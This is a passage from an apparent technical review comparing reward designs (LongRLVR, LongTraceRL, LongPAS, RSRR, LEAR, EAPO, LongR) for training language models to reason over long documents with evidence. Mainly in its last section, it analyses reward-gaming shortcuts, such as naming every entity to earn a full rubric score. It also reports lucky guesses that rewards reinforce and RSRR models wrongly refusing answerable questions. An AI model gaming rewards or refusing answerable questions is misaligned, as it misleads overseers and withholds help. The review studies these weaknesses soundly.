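Question quality affected the score about as much as some parts of the reward did. The 7B model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 when trained on the best-rated candidates, 36.6 on middle-rated ones, and 34.8 on the worst. Keeping the easy questions lowered the score to 35.6, and removing the hard ones lowered it to 35.8. LongRLVR trained on the worst-rated candidates still scored higher than outcome training on the best-rated ones, which reached 32.4. The evidence reward therefore seems to work even with some bad data, though a low rating could reflect an unclear question or a wrong answer as well as badly marked evidence.

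Performance also held up when Chen and colleagues split the test documents into 16 to 128 passages, although training always used 64. The model had apparently not learned a method that works only for passages of a certain size.

### Rewarding the entities along a reasoning chain

In LongTraceRL, Lin and colleagues reward the model for naming specific people, places and things instead of listing passages. They also make the distractors more confusing. Their questions come from eight-step walks along links between Wikipedia pages. A language model turns each walk into a question about the last page, disguises the names and dates, and records the entities that a solver must identify along the way.

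A search agent then tries each question five times. Lin and colleagues keep a question if the agent answers it correctly at least once, and take the distractors from one successful attempt. They first add documents that the agent opened but did not cite, because these looked promising enough to read. If the context is still shorter than 128,000 tokens, they add search results that the agent never opened. The final training set has 2,815 questions.

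The rubric score is the share of recorded entities that appear in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. Only right answers receive it:

reward for a right answer = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score

Wrong answers earn 0. Suppose a question has eight recorded entities and the best response in the group names six. A right answer that names three has a rubric score of 0.5 and a reward of 0.85, while a right answer that names all six earns 1. In the Dell example, this could favor the documented answer over the lucky guess, but it would not reward the response that quoted the Texas sentence and then answered Austin. The rubric also doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong.

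The table gives average scores on five long-context benchmarks. It also includes models that Lin and colleagues trained with LongRLVR's data and evidence reward.

| Model | No training | LongRLVR data and reward | LongTraceRL data, outcome reward | LongTraceRL data, outcome reward + rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
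| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

The rubric adds 5.3 points for the 4B model but only 0.9 and 1.4 for the larger ones. Those two smaller gains could easily be due to chance, because one of the five benchmarks has just 100 questions and Lin and colleagues reported the best of ten checkpoints from each run. For the 30B model, the outcome reward alone did slightly better on two of the benchmarks.

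LongRLVR did much less well in Lin and colleagues' experiments than in those of its designers, Chen and colleagues. On the two benchmarks both groups used, LongBench v2 and LongReason, Lin and colleagues found changes of −0.9 to +2.2 points compared with no training, whereas Chen and colleagues had found gains of 3.9 to 12.8. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues started with models that already reason at length. They also used the same training settings for every method, and these may suit LongTraceRL best. They did not train on LongRLVR's questions with an outcome reward alone, so their results don't isolate the contribution of its evidence reward.

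Lin and colleagues also trained the 4B model with easier distractors, keeping the rubric and the questions the same:

| Source of distractors | Distractors that mention a recorded entity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1% | 55.7 |
| One search for the question | 15% | 56.7 |
| Random selection from the agent's records | 42% | 57.4 |
| Agent's records, opened documents first | 50% | 59.0 |

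Scores were higher with harder distractors, but most of the gain from the last increase in difficulty comes from the benchmark with 100 questions. The rubric seems to matter more than the difficulty of the distractors, since training with the rubric and random distractors gave a better score (55.7) than training with the hardest distractors and no rubric (53.7).

When Lin and colleagues gave the rubric score to wrong answers too, the average fell from 59.0 to 57.1. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' preference for a small unconditional reward, since Lin and colleagues only compared giving wrong answers the full rubric score with giving them none. Lowering the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the average to 58.3, and raising it to 0.5 reduced the average to 57.1. The rubric also made responses longer. Around step 120, many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer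 and so received no reward. The model then wrote shorter responses for a while.

### Reducing the penalty for good steps

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, address the problem that the rubric ignores, a response that finds the right facts but ends in a wrong answer. Their method, LongPAS, adds no reward at all. It reduces the penalty on the good steps of wrong responses:

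advantage of a step = advantage of the response × (1 − wrong × valid × similarity)

Here "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A judge model sets "valid" to 1 if the step agrees with a reference solution and to 0 otherwise. "Similarity" measures how close the step is in meaning to that solution.

Under the outcome reward alone, the Dell response that answered Austin had an advantage of −1 on every token. If its step about Texas is valid and has a similarity of 0.8, that step's advantage becomes −0.2. The claim that Austin is the highest city isn't valid, so it keeps its −1. The lucky guess keeps its +1, because LongPAS doesn't change the advantages of responses with right answers. Peng and colleagues chose not to give good steps a positive advantage, since that might encourage plausible reasoning that doesn't lead to the right answer.

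Peng and colleagues extracted facts from Wikipedia pages, linked them into chains of 2 to 30 steps and had a language model write a question for each chain. During training, the model being trained turns each chain into a reference solution, so that the solution resembles its own style. Using solutions from Gemini-2.5-Pro instead lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 64.9 to 62.9 on FRAMES, a set of questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles.

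Peng and colleagues compared LongPAS with outcome training for six models on FRAMES, LongBench v2 and a set of multi-hop questions. LongPAS scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with average gains of 3.4 points on FRAMES, 2.6 on LongBench v2 and 4.5 on the multi-hop questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking accounts for about 60% of the gain on LongBench v2, where it scored 48.3 before training, 44.5 with outcome training and 54.3 with LongPAS.

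Outcome training alone was sometimes very effective. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 46.8 to 60.9 on FRAMES, and LongPAS added another 4.0 points. The choice of questions probably helped. Peng and colleagues kept 2,012 of 14,577 questions, all of which Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered correctly in 25% to 75% of its attempts, so most groups had both right and wrong answers. LongPAS needs this mixture too, since it has no penalty to reduce when every answer is wrong. It therefore can't help with the questions where Chen and colleagues expect outcome training to fail most severely.

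The judge's decision about validity appears essential. With similarity alone, the 4B model still beat outcome training on FRAMES but scored lower on the other two benchmarks.

Peng and colleagues also report that wrong responses to FRAMES questions mentioned more of the required entities than of the required relations between them. They conclude that connecting facts is harder for the model than finding them, whereas Guan and colleagues had identified finding evidence as the bottleneck. But naming an entity is easier than stating a complete relation, so the gap alone doesn't show which skill is weaker.

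### Rewarding relevance and refusal

The designs so far assume that the context contains the answer. *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026) also trains a model to refuse when the answer is missing. Its method, RSRR, starts with multi-hop questions whose useful documents are known. Some training examples contain only those documents, some also contain distractors, and some have every useful document replaced with distractors. In the last case, the correct response is a fixed refusal code.

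The marked documents determine when the model should refuse, but the reward does not check whether the model used them. Instead, a separate ranking model scores how relevant a text is to the question:

relevance reward = score of the model's reasoning − score of the most relevant document

Rajapakse and de Rijke say that this encourages the model to combine evidence from several documents. But the score of the most relevant document is the same for every response to a given question, so subtracting it doesn't change which response earns more. In effect, RSRR rewards reasoning that the ranking model scores as relevant, whether its content comes from the documents, comes from memory or is made up.

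The total also includes a reward for fluent writing, a gain or loss of one point for the format, and a gain or loss for the answer that rises from 3 to 7 points during training. Rajapakse and de Rijke trained LLaMA-3.2-3B using PPO with and without the relevance reward. The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Measure | No training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
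| Correct refusals, no useful documents | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, useful documents only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrong refusals, useful documents only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong refusals, distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

The relevance reward raises accuracy with distractors by 9.4 points. It also makes the model refuse answerable questions less often, possibly because a refusal leaves little room for relevant reasoning. But the trained model still wrongly refuses at least about twice as often as the untrained one. The abstract reports relative gains for RSRR of 39.8% in robustness to distractors and 43.3% in correct refusals, while the averages above give about 34% and 44%.

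The figures for wrong refusals also seem to conflict with the accuracy figures. On StrategyQA with distractors, the RSRR model reportedly refuses 85.6% of the questions but answers 34.5% correctly. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the same responses. Perhaps the refusal figures are shares of the wrong answers, or come from different prompts. The ranking of the models may still hold, but how often they wrongly refuse is uncertain.

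### What marked evidence costs and what it misses

Most of the computation for a marked list happens before training. Chen and colleagues' procedure uses three candidates for each of four groups, so Qwen3-235B-A22B must write and rate about 600,000 questions to keep 46,000. Lin and colleagues ran a search agent five times on every question. Once the lists exist, comparing passage numbers or searching for names takes almost no computation. LongPAS, by contrast, needs a judge to read the steps of wrong responses throughout training.

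Xiao and colleagues, whose team includes LongRLVR's first author, say that reference answers and rubrics from people or strong models are expensive and slow to produce, and they propose paragraph reconstruction as an alternative. A stronger model may also be unavailable. A 235-billion-parameter model can mark evidence for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the developers of the largest models have no stronger model to use.

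The lists can also leave out valid evidence. In LongRLVR, the model that marks the passages is given only one group of related passages at a time, so it can't mark a passage outside that group that states the same fact. Clustering should put many restatements in the same group, but not all of them. The same model then rates its own lists, and Chen and colleagues report no human check.

Leaving a useful passage off the marked list can seriously harm training when the model already answers well. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right, seven list the marked passages, and one lists different passages that support the answer equally well. The seven receive a reward of 2 and the eighth receives 1, giving it an advantage of −2.65. Training would strongly discourage this correct, well-supported response, which an outcome reward would have left alone. A much smaller evidence reward would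 produce the same advantage.

Marking too many passages causes a milder version of the same problem. In the Mehrikans example, passage 3 adds little to passage 29, so a model that lists only 29, 59 and 61 has what it needs but gets an F-score of 0.79.

Lin and colleagues' rubric is less strict when a fact appears in several documents, because a model can find an entity in any document, including one marked as a distractor. But a response that reaches the answer through entities not in the rubric loses part of the reward, and if every response in the group is right, GRPO would again magnify that penalty.

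RSRR assumes that a question becomes unanswerable when distractors replace the marked documents, but Rajapakse and de Rijke do not report checking this. If a distractor contains the answer, the model loses up to 7 points for giving it and learns to refuse a question it could answer.

LongPAS is the least vulnerable to incomplete marking. If a wrong response contains a good step that the reference solution lacks, that step gets the same penalty as in ordinary outcome training. Incomplete marking doesn't affect right answers. However, a judge that wrongly accepts a bad step can still weaken the penalty that step should get.

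None of these papers measures how often the marked lists omit valid evidence. For LongRLVR, researchers could take correct answers with low F-scores and ask people whether the passages the model selected support those answers. If the passages often did, the reward would partly be training the model to match the marking model's choices among equally good passages.

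## Training experiments that score evidence without a marked list

Marking the useful passages takes a lot of work, and the marks can leave out good evidence. Researchers have tried three ways to define useful evidence without them. LEAR rewards evidence from which the model can answer the question correctly. EAPO rewards evidence that a judge model prefers to the evidence in the other rollouts. LongR rewards quotations that a language model can predict much better with the document than without it.

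### LEAR: answering from the evidence alone

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, train a model to shorten search results before another model answers from them. They called the method LEAR in July 2025 and have since renamed it EviOmni. The model reads a question and five Wikipedia passages, then writes a rationale about which passages are relevant, followed by a short extract.

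Earlier extraction methods did not include a rationale. To see whether one helps, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 620 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, removing the rationales from one copy's training data. They tested both on questions whose passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the extracts included the answer 75.2% of the time with a rationale and 70.8% without one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the figures were 67.7% and 60.6%.

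An extract can contain the right words without making clear that they answer the question. LEAR's reward therefore depends on whether the model can answer from the extract. In each rollout, the model answers three times, with different parts of the text available:

| Answer | Passages | Rationale | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rationale answer | Yes | Yes | No |
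| Evidence answer | No | No | Yes |

For the evidence answer, Zhao and colleagues mask the passages and the rationale in the input and make the model process the rest from scratch. Blocking attention to the masked text would not be enough, because the model's internal representation of the extract already carries information from the passages.

Each answer earns an F-score for the words it shares with the correct answer, with precision and recall counting equally. If the correct answer is "Fort Davis", then "Fort Davis, Texas" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.8. The total reward is:

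total reward = 0.8 × average answer score + 0.1 × average length score + 0.1 × format score

The length score is higher when the extract is short and the rationale is long relative to it. An extract gets full marks for length if it is at most a tenth as long as the passages.

Suppose that the model in the Dell example can answer Fort Davis from the sentence about Texas alone but not from the office lease alone, and that its rationale answer always matches its full-context answer. The response that quotes the sentence and answers Fort Davis has three right answers, and the lucky guess has two. The response that ended in Austin has one, because the model answers Fort Davis when given only the sentence it quoted. The Nashville response has none. If length and format are equal, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as when an evidence reward counts half as much as the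 answer reward.

But if the model can also guess Fort Davis from the lease, it gets the same reward for the guess as for the documented answer. Larger models could guess correctly fairly often. Without any passages, a fine-tuned 7B model gave exactly the right answer to 25% of the test questions from Natural Questions and 47% of those from TriviaQA. For about a fifth of the training questions, the retrieved passages don't contain the expected answer. On those questions, the reward can favor an extract to which the model has added an answer from memory.

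Zhao and colleagues also change how GRPO rescales rewards. If two rollouts earn 0.49 and 0.51, ordinary GRPO divides by their standard deviation, 0.01, and gives them advantages of −1 and +1. LEAR never divides by less than 0.1, so the advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. The same change would help other designs that give evidence a small weight. In a group where every answer is right and half the rollouts earn an extra 0.1 for evidence, the change would reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.5.

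### What LEAR's evidence answer adds

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and tested them on that dataset and others. A second model of the same size, which they had fine-tuned to answer from retrieved passages, then answered the questions from the extracts. The table gives the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

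| Model size | Dataset | No passages | All passages | Extract from prompting alone | Extract from LEAR | Passage length ÷ LEAR extract length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Natural Questions | 13.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 38.1 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 29.1 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 38.8 |
| 1.5B | HotpotQA | 12.4 | 19.2 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 33.0 |
| 7B | Natural Questions | 25.0 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 17.9 |
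| 7B | TriviaQA | 47.3 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 17.6 |
| 7B | HotpotQA | 18.0 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 16.5 |

The extracts preserve almost everything the answering model needs, and on HotpotQA they work better than the full passages. Compressing five 100-word passages by a factor of 38 leaves about 13 words, which is often little more than a sentence containing the answer.

The benefit was larger in two tests that mixed the useful paragraphs with eight or nine distractors. With the 1.5B model, giving the answering model LEAR's extracts instead of every paragraph raised the score from 32.4 to 38.8 on 2WikiQA and from 11.8 to 18.0 on MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues also added up to eight irrelevant passages to the five retrieved ones. LEAR did better with all eight added than FilCo, an older extraction method that learns by imitation, did with none.

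These comparisons show that a good extract is useful, but not that rewarding the evidence answer made it good. An ablation on the 1.5B model tested this by varying which answers earned a reward. When only the full-context answer did, which is close to an ordinary outcome reward, the average over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA was 38.6. It was 39.1 with only the evidence answer and 39.5 with all three answers. Rewarding the evidence and rationale answers as well therefore adds about 0.9 points, mostly from Natural Questions, the dataset used for training.

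This small gain fits Chen and colleagues' theory. A typical training question here needs one fact from about 500 words of text, so a single passage often contains everything the model needs, and in that case an answer reward already provides a strong gradient. LEAR's rollouts also put the extract directly before the full-context answer, so a bad extract can spoil that answer even when only the answer earns a reward.

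Zhao and colleagues also inserted LEAR into Search-R1, an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning. The extracts were about a ninth as long as the retrieved text. Average accuracy rose from 36.3 to 37.4 for the 7B agent and from 39.7 to 39.9 for the 32B one. Six of the ten individual scores rose and four fell, on samples of only 500 questions, so the main benefit for agents is the shorter context.

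### EAPO: comparing the evidence of a whole group

In EAPO, the judge needs neither a marked list nor the correct answer to score evidence. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* describes a judge that receives the question and the quotations from every rollout in the group, and compares them. It considers how relevant, complete, specific and consistent each set of quotations is, and gives each set a whole number from 1 to 5. The algorithm then rescales the scores within the group to lie between 0 and 1, and combines them with the other rewards:

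total reward = 0.1 × format reward + 0.3 × evidence reward + 0.6 × answer reward

A response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. In the correct format, a response with a wrong answer gets at most 0.4, even with the best evidence, and one with a right answer gets at least 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, even with the worst evidence. So the lucky guess still gets a higher reward than the response that found the sentence about Texas but answered Austin.

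Under the prompt, the judge must score each set of quotations relative to the others and reserve a 5 for a set that is clearly better than its competitors. This makes it easier to distinguish between rollouts that are all fairly good, but a 5 doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence. If two rollouts quote the same perfect sentence, neither is clearly better than the other, so a judge that follows the prompt strictly would have to give both less than a 5.

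Rescaling can distort the scores further. Guan and colleagues don't give a formula, but suppose the lowest score in a group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In a group of six, the size they use, one score of 5 and five of 4 would then produce the same rewards as one score of 5 and five of 1, so a slightly less complete quotation would get the same reward as an irrelevant one.

### Retraining the judge

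Guan and colleagues start with a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as the judge and retrain it every 20 steps, because a judge that can separate good evidence from bad early in training may not detect the smaller differences between rollouts later. They collect cases in which the judge's score agreed with the outcome, meaning that a high score preceded a right answer or a low score preceded a wrong one. They then fine-tune the judge to reproduce its assessments in those cases.

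The four Dell responses show a weakness in this filter. The judge would presumably give the sentence about Texas a high score and the passages about the lease and Tennessee low ones. Guan and colleagues' filter would keep the documented Fort Davis answer and the Nashville answer. It would discard the lucky guess, where poor evidence preceded a right answer, and the Austin response, where good evidence preceded a wrong one. An evidence reward is needed for cases like the two discarded responses, because an outcome reward already handles the other two correctly.

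The filter keeps the judge from learning that every right answer had good evidence. But it could still teach the judge to prefer evidence that resembles what appears in successful responses, which doesn't always support the answer. One way to check would be to measure the judge's accuracy on lucky guesses, and on good quotations that led to wrong answers, before and after retraining.

### EAPO's results

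Guan and colleagues trained three models on 4,664 questions. Some came from MuSiQue, padded with extra text to between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and others required combining text and tables in long Wikipedia articles. The table shows averages over eight question-answering tests.

| Model | No training | Outcome reward | EAPO | Added by EAPO over outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 1.2 |
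| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 3.9 |

EAPO scores higher than the outcome reward in 22 of the 24 comparisons and ties in the other two. The outcome-trained models evidently write out their evidence too, because Guan and colleagues score that evidence during training. The gains therefore don't come simply from making the model quote before it answers.

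The size of the gains is less certain. About 40% of the Instruct model's total improvement comes from MuSiQue, which is also a source of training questions. The model's score there rises from 51.5 to 59.5. A quarter of the Thinking model's improvement comes from questions about structured data, where its score rises from 63.0 to 70.4. Those scores match 17 and 19 right answers out of 27, so the difference may be only two questions. Guan and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

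Guan and colleagues also chose the evidence weight by looking at the same benchmarks. As they moved weight from the answer to the evidence, the Thinking model's average rose from 59.2 with no evidence reward to 63.1 at a weight of 0.3, then fell back to 59.2 at 0.5. At 0.5, the answer counts for only 0.4, so a response with the best evidence and a wrong answer gets a higher reward than one with the worst evidence and a right answer. They suggest that this weight distracts the model from the final answer. Because the average falls so sharply above 0.3, other designers can't assume that 0.3 will suit their data.

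The ablation with a frozen judge tests whether retraining the judge matters. On MuSiQue, the model trained with a frozen judge stopped improving after about step 50, while the one trained with a retrained judge kept improving. One pass through the training questions takes about 73 steps at 64 questions per step, so the two curves separate only late in training. The comparison covers only one dataset and apparently one run of each kind. It supports retraining, but the frozen judge evidently provides much of the early benefit.

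Guan and colleagues also tested the judge separately. They gave it six sets of quotations for a question and checked whether its top-ranked set was the one closest to evidence that Gemini-2.5-Pro had extracted with knowledge of the answer. The judge started at 69.0% accuracy, well above the roughly 17% expected from random choice, and reached 74.0% after 60 steps, which included about three rounds of retraining. The test measured closeness by how much of the Gemini evidence each set recovered, so it didn't penalize extra quotations.

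Three people then checked the quotations in responses to 100 questions that both the EAPO model and the outcome-trained model had answered correctly. They judged whether the quotations alone were enough to support each answer, without knowing which model had produced it. On average, they accepted 97.3% of the EAPO model's responses and 92.6% of the outcome-trained model's. The difference is about five questions, so it could partly be chance. The second figure is perhaps more informative, because it means that only about 7% of these correct answers lacked adequate support even without an evidence reward. Lucky guesses may be more common on harder questions, which are less likely to be in a sample that both models answered correctly.

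Guan and colleagues also sorted the errors on LongBench v2. Compared with outcome training, EAPO reduced evidence errors from 17.7% to 13.5% and reasoning errors from 20.7% to 15.4%. The researchers attribute the drop in reasoning errors to better evidence, but they define a reasoning error as flawed logic from correct evidence, so those responses already had the evidence they needed. A reward that mainly improved the search for evidence should have reduced evidence errors more than reasoning errors. EAPO may also have taught the model to reason better, or to choose quotations that are easier to reason from.

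The two reductions total 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the three parts of LongBench v2 in the main results rose by only 2.0, 5.9 and 7.4 points. Either another type of error became more common, or the error analysis covers a different set of questions.

### LongR: quotations that the document makes predictable

In *LongR*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present their method as an alternative to both LongRLVR and EAPO. They object that LongRLVR has to cut documents into numbered passages, which can separate related information. They also consider EAPO's learned judge unstable and think retraining it takes too much compute. The extra compute seems to be small, since Guan and colleagues report about 2 GPU-hours for training the judge, compared with about 72 for the reinforcement learning of a 30B model. But a fixed formula does let anyone recalculate the reward and get the same number.

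LongR's prompt invites the model to quote from the document in square brackets while it reasons. A program extracts the quotations, and a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, called the verifier, measures how surprising each one is. The measure is the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to each token. A high loss means that the verifier found the text hard to predict. The verifier calculates it twice, once for the quotation by itself (the prior loss) and once with the question and the document in front of it (the conditional loss):

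reward for a quotation = 1 − conditional loss / prior loss

A quotation with a prior loss of 5.0 and a conditional loss of 0.45 earns a reward of 1 − 0.45/5.0 = 0.91. These losses mean that the verifier gives a typical token of the quotation a probability of about 0.7% without the document and about 64% with it. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence containing a long random identifier earns 0.91. A commonplace sentence from the same document earns 0.38, because the verifier could predict much of it without the document.

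The reward depends on the proportion by which the loss falls. A sentence with a prior loss of only 1.0 would need a conditional loss of 0.09 to receive a reward of 0.91. Yu and colleagues chose this proportion after a reward for the absolute fall in loss did no better for the 8B model than an outcome reward. They also tried a threshold that gave a reward of 1 to any quotation scoring above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. This raised the 8B model's score on LongBench v2 to 34.1, compared with 36.2 for the proportional reward.

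A response's evidence reward is the average score of its different quotations, or zero if it quotes nothing. The total reward also includes 1 point for the correct format and 2 points for a right answer. A quotation can score at most 1, but its score has no lower limit. For example, if a quotation has a prior loss of 0.5 and the document raises that loss to 1.5, the quotation scores −2.

Unlike the other computed measures of usefulness, this formula doesn't include the answer. LEAR and the consistency reward from Ramnath and colleagues depend on how well someone could answer with the evidence, while LongR measures how well the document explains the quotation. A language model can easily continue a sentence it has just read, so almost any accurate quotation of unusual text will earn a good score. Relevance affects the score only to the extent that the question makes some parts of the document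 easier for the verifier to predict than others. Still, in Yu and colleagues' own audits, relevant quotations scored 0.25 to 0.40 higher on average than irrelevant ones from the same document.

### LongR's results

Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 20,000 general examples, none made specifically for long documents. They then used DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train each model for 100 steps on contexts of up to 16,000 tokens and another 100 steps on contexts of up to 32,000. If they kept DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, the quotation reward could not guide training on those groups.

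The most useful comparison is with a control that had the same quotation prompt in training and testing but no reward for the quotations. The table gives the 8B model's scores on LongBench v2 by document length.

| Training | Overall | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.64 | 31.46 | 24.45 | 22.97 |
| Outcome reward, ordinary prompt | 32.84 | 38.06 | 28.75 | 32.29 |
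| Outcome reward, quotation prompt | 31.81 | 33.89 | 31.16 | 29.63 |
| Outcome reward and quotation reward (LongR) | 36.23 | 38.75 | 32.67 | 39.12 |

LongR scores 4.4 points higher than the control with the same prompt. That control scores slightly lower than the model trained with the ordinary prompt, so inviting the model to quote doesn't help by itself. The RARE experiments lacked this control, and the comparison is good evidence that the reward contributes something beyond a change of format.

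The gain of more than 9 points in LongR's abstract is over the model before any reinforcement learning. Outcome training alone provides over half of that gain. Qwen's own release of the 8B model, which has had much more extensive training, scores 32.99 in its thinking mode.

The results show less clearly where the reward helps. LongR's advantage over the outcome-trained model with the ordinary prompt grows with document length, from 0.7 points to 3.9 and then 6.8, as expected if the reward taught the model to find information. But its gains over the control that shares its prompt are 4.9, 1.5 and 9.5 points, which don't follow that pattern. The two outcome-trained models differ by 4.2 points on short documents, so a different prompt or training run can considerably shift the scores for individual document lengths.

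Yu and colleagues retested the same trained 8B model with other random seeds for sampling its answers. The overall scores were 36.23, 37.77 and 35.79, with a mean of 36.60 and a standard deviation of 1.04. All three are well above the control's 31.81, so luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the difference. But all three scores come from one checkpoint, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Training LongR and the control several times each would show that variation.

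The overall score varied by about one point across the three seeds, which also makes several of the smaller experiments hard to interpret. Limiting negative scores to −1 raised the overall score to 36.98, which is within that range. Replacing the 4B verifier with a 32B one raised it to 36.83, and a 1.7B verifier gave 34.59. The model trained with the 1.7B verifier still did better than either outcome-trained model. This fits the idea that the score depends largely on recognizing copied text, which doesn't require a very capable model.

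The 4B model improved by a similar amount, from 30.4 with an outcome reward to 35.4 with LongR. These gains on LongBench v2 are comparable to the 3.8 to 6.7 points Chen and colleagues reported for LongRLVR, although the models differ and LongR needs no marked passages.

On RULER, LongR again seems to do more than help the model find text. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the 8B model scored 45.6 with LongR and 30.4 with outcome training on questions that require connecting facts. On needle-in-a-haystack tasks, where the model only has to find a sentence planted in unrelated text, it scored 58.6 with LongR and 57.6 with outcome training, both below its 61.6 before any reinforcement learning. At 64,000 tokens, LongR's gains over outcome training were 19.0 points on connecting facts and 3.8 on needle-in-a-haystack tasks. Perhaps quoting helps mainly by keeping facts close at hand while the model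 connects them. But the outcome-trained model used the ordinary prompt, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of rewarding the quotations.

The gains were smaller on InfiniteBench, a set of tests with documents of around 100,000 tokens or more. LongR raised the average score from 48.1 to 50.2 for the 8B model and from 45.0 to 47.6 for the 4B model.

### Where the three rewards would disagree

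Nobody seems to have scored the same quotations with all three methods, but the methods' definitions suggest how the scores would differ. The table applies the three methods to text that a model might offer as evidence for the Dell question.

| Text offered as evidence | LEAR | EAPO | LongR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about Dell's rank in Texas, quoted exactly | High, if the model knows the towns of Texas | High | High |
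| A passage about the lease on Dell's offices, quoted exactly | Low, unless the model can guess the answer from it | Low | Fairly high, because its dates and sums are hard to predict without the document |
| An accurate paraphrase of the sentence about Texas | High | High | Lower than for the exact quotation |
| "Fort Davis is the highest city in Texas", written from memory | High | Probably high | Lower, because the verifier can't copy the name from the document |
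| The sentence about Texas with several irrelevant paragraphs | High if the model can ignore the extra text, with a small loss for length | Lower than for the sentence alone | High, if the paragraphs are also exact quotations |

The sentence from memory shows the difference most clearly. LEAR rewards that sentence because it leads to the right answer. EAPO's judge sees only the question and the competing quotations, so it can't check whether the sentence comes from the document. LongR comes closest to checking this, though it would also reward the lease, which is in the document but doesn't answer the question.

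LEAR and EAPO would also score incomplete evidence differently. Suppose a question needs four passages and a rollout has found three. If the model can't answer without the fourth, LEAR's evidence answer will usually earn no reward, which is the same problem an outcome reward has in Chen and colleagues' theory. EAPO's judge can rate three useful passages above two, which gives the model credit for partial progress.

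LongR averages the scores of the model's quotations, so the formula has no equivalent of recall. One quotation that scores 0.9 gets the same reward as four that each score 0.9, and adding a necessary quotation that scores 0.6 would lower the reward. Only the answer reward encourages the model to keep looking until it has all the evidence.

The three methods differ less in how they weight evidence than in how they define it. EAPO gives evidence half the weight of the answer, LongR's quotations can earn at most half as much as a right answer, and LEAR's evidence answer counts half as much as its other two answers together. So in a group with both right and wrong answers, all three would usually still encourage a lucky guess, though less than a well-supported answer. The difference would be especially small in LongR, because two accurate quotations usually differ in score by much less than 1.

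Of the three methods, LongR has the largest reported gain over an outcome reward, even though its score depends least on whether a quotation is relevant. The models and tests differ too much to rank the methods by these gains. But rewarding a model for quoting its document accurately may improve its answers even if the reward does little to teach it which sentences to quote. One could test this by training a fourth model with a reward for any exact quotation, relevant or not, and comparing it with LongR.

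## Whether the reward can be earned without better evidence

A model's evidence reward can rise during training because the model finds better evidence, or because it finds an easier way to score well. The table compares six designs by what lowers the evidence reward, whether it depends on the answer being correct, and how much it can add to the total reward.

| Design | Does irrelevant text lower it? | Does missing evidence lower it? | Does it depend on a right answer? | Most it can add |
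|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARE | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| LongRLVR | Slightly | Strongly | 90% of it does | 1, when a right answer earns 1 |
| LongTraceRL | No | Yes | Entirely | 0.3, when a right answer earns 0.7 |
| LEAR | Slightly, through the length score, or if it causes a wrong answer | Only if it causes a wrong answer | On the answer given from the extract alone | About 0.27 of a total of 1 |
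| EAPO | If the judge notices | If the judge notices | No | 0.3, when a right answer earns 0.6 |
| LongR | If it scores below the other quotations | No | No | 1, when a right answer earns 2 |

These definitions allow some shortcuts. LongTraceRL's rubric counts only the recorded entities in a response, so a model that answers correctly could earn the full rubric score by naming every person and place in the documents. LEAR's length score strengthens the incentive to produce an extract that states only the answer.

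### How much extra text a model can include

LongRLVR's F-score discourages a model from listing every passage, but it tolerates a good deal of extra text. Suppose that a question needs four passages out of fifty. With β = 2, the F-score simplifies to:

F = 5 × marked passages listed / (16 + all passages listed)

| Passages listed | F-score |
|---|---|
| All fifty | 0.30 |
| Three marked, one unmarked | 0.75 |
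| Four marked, six unmarked | 0.77 |
| Four marked, four unmarked | 0.83 |
| Four marked, none unmarked | 1 |

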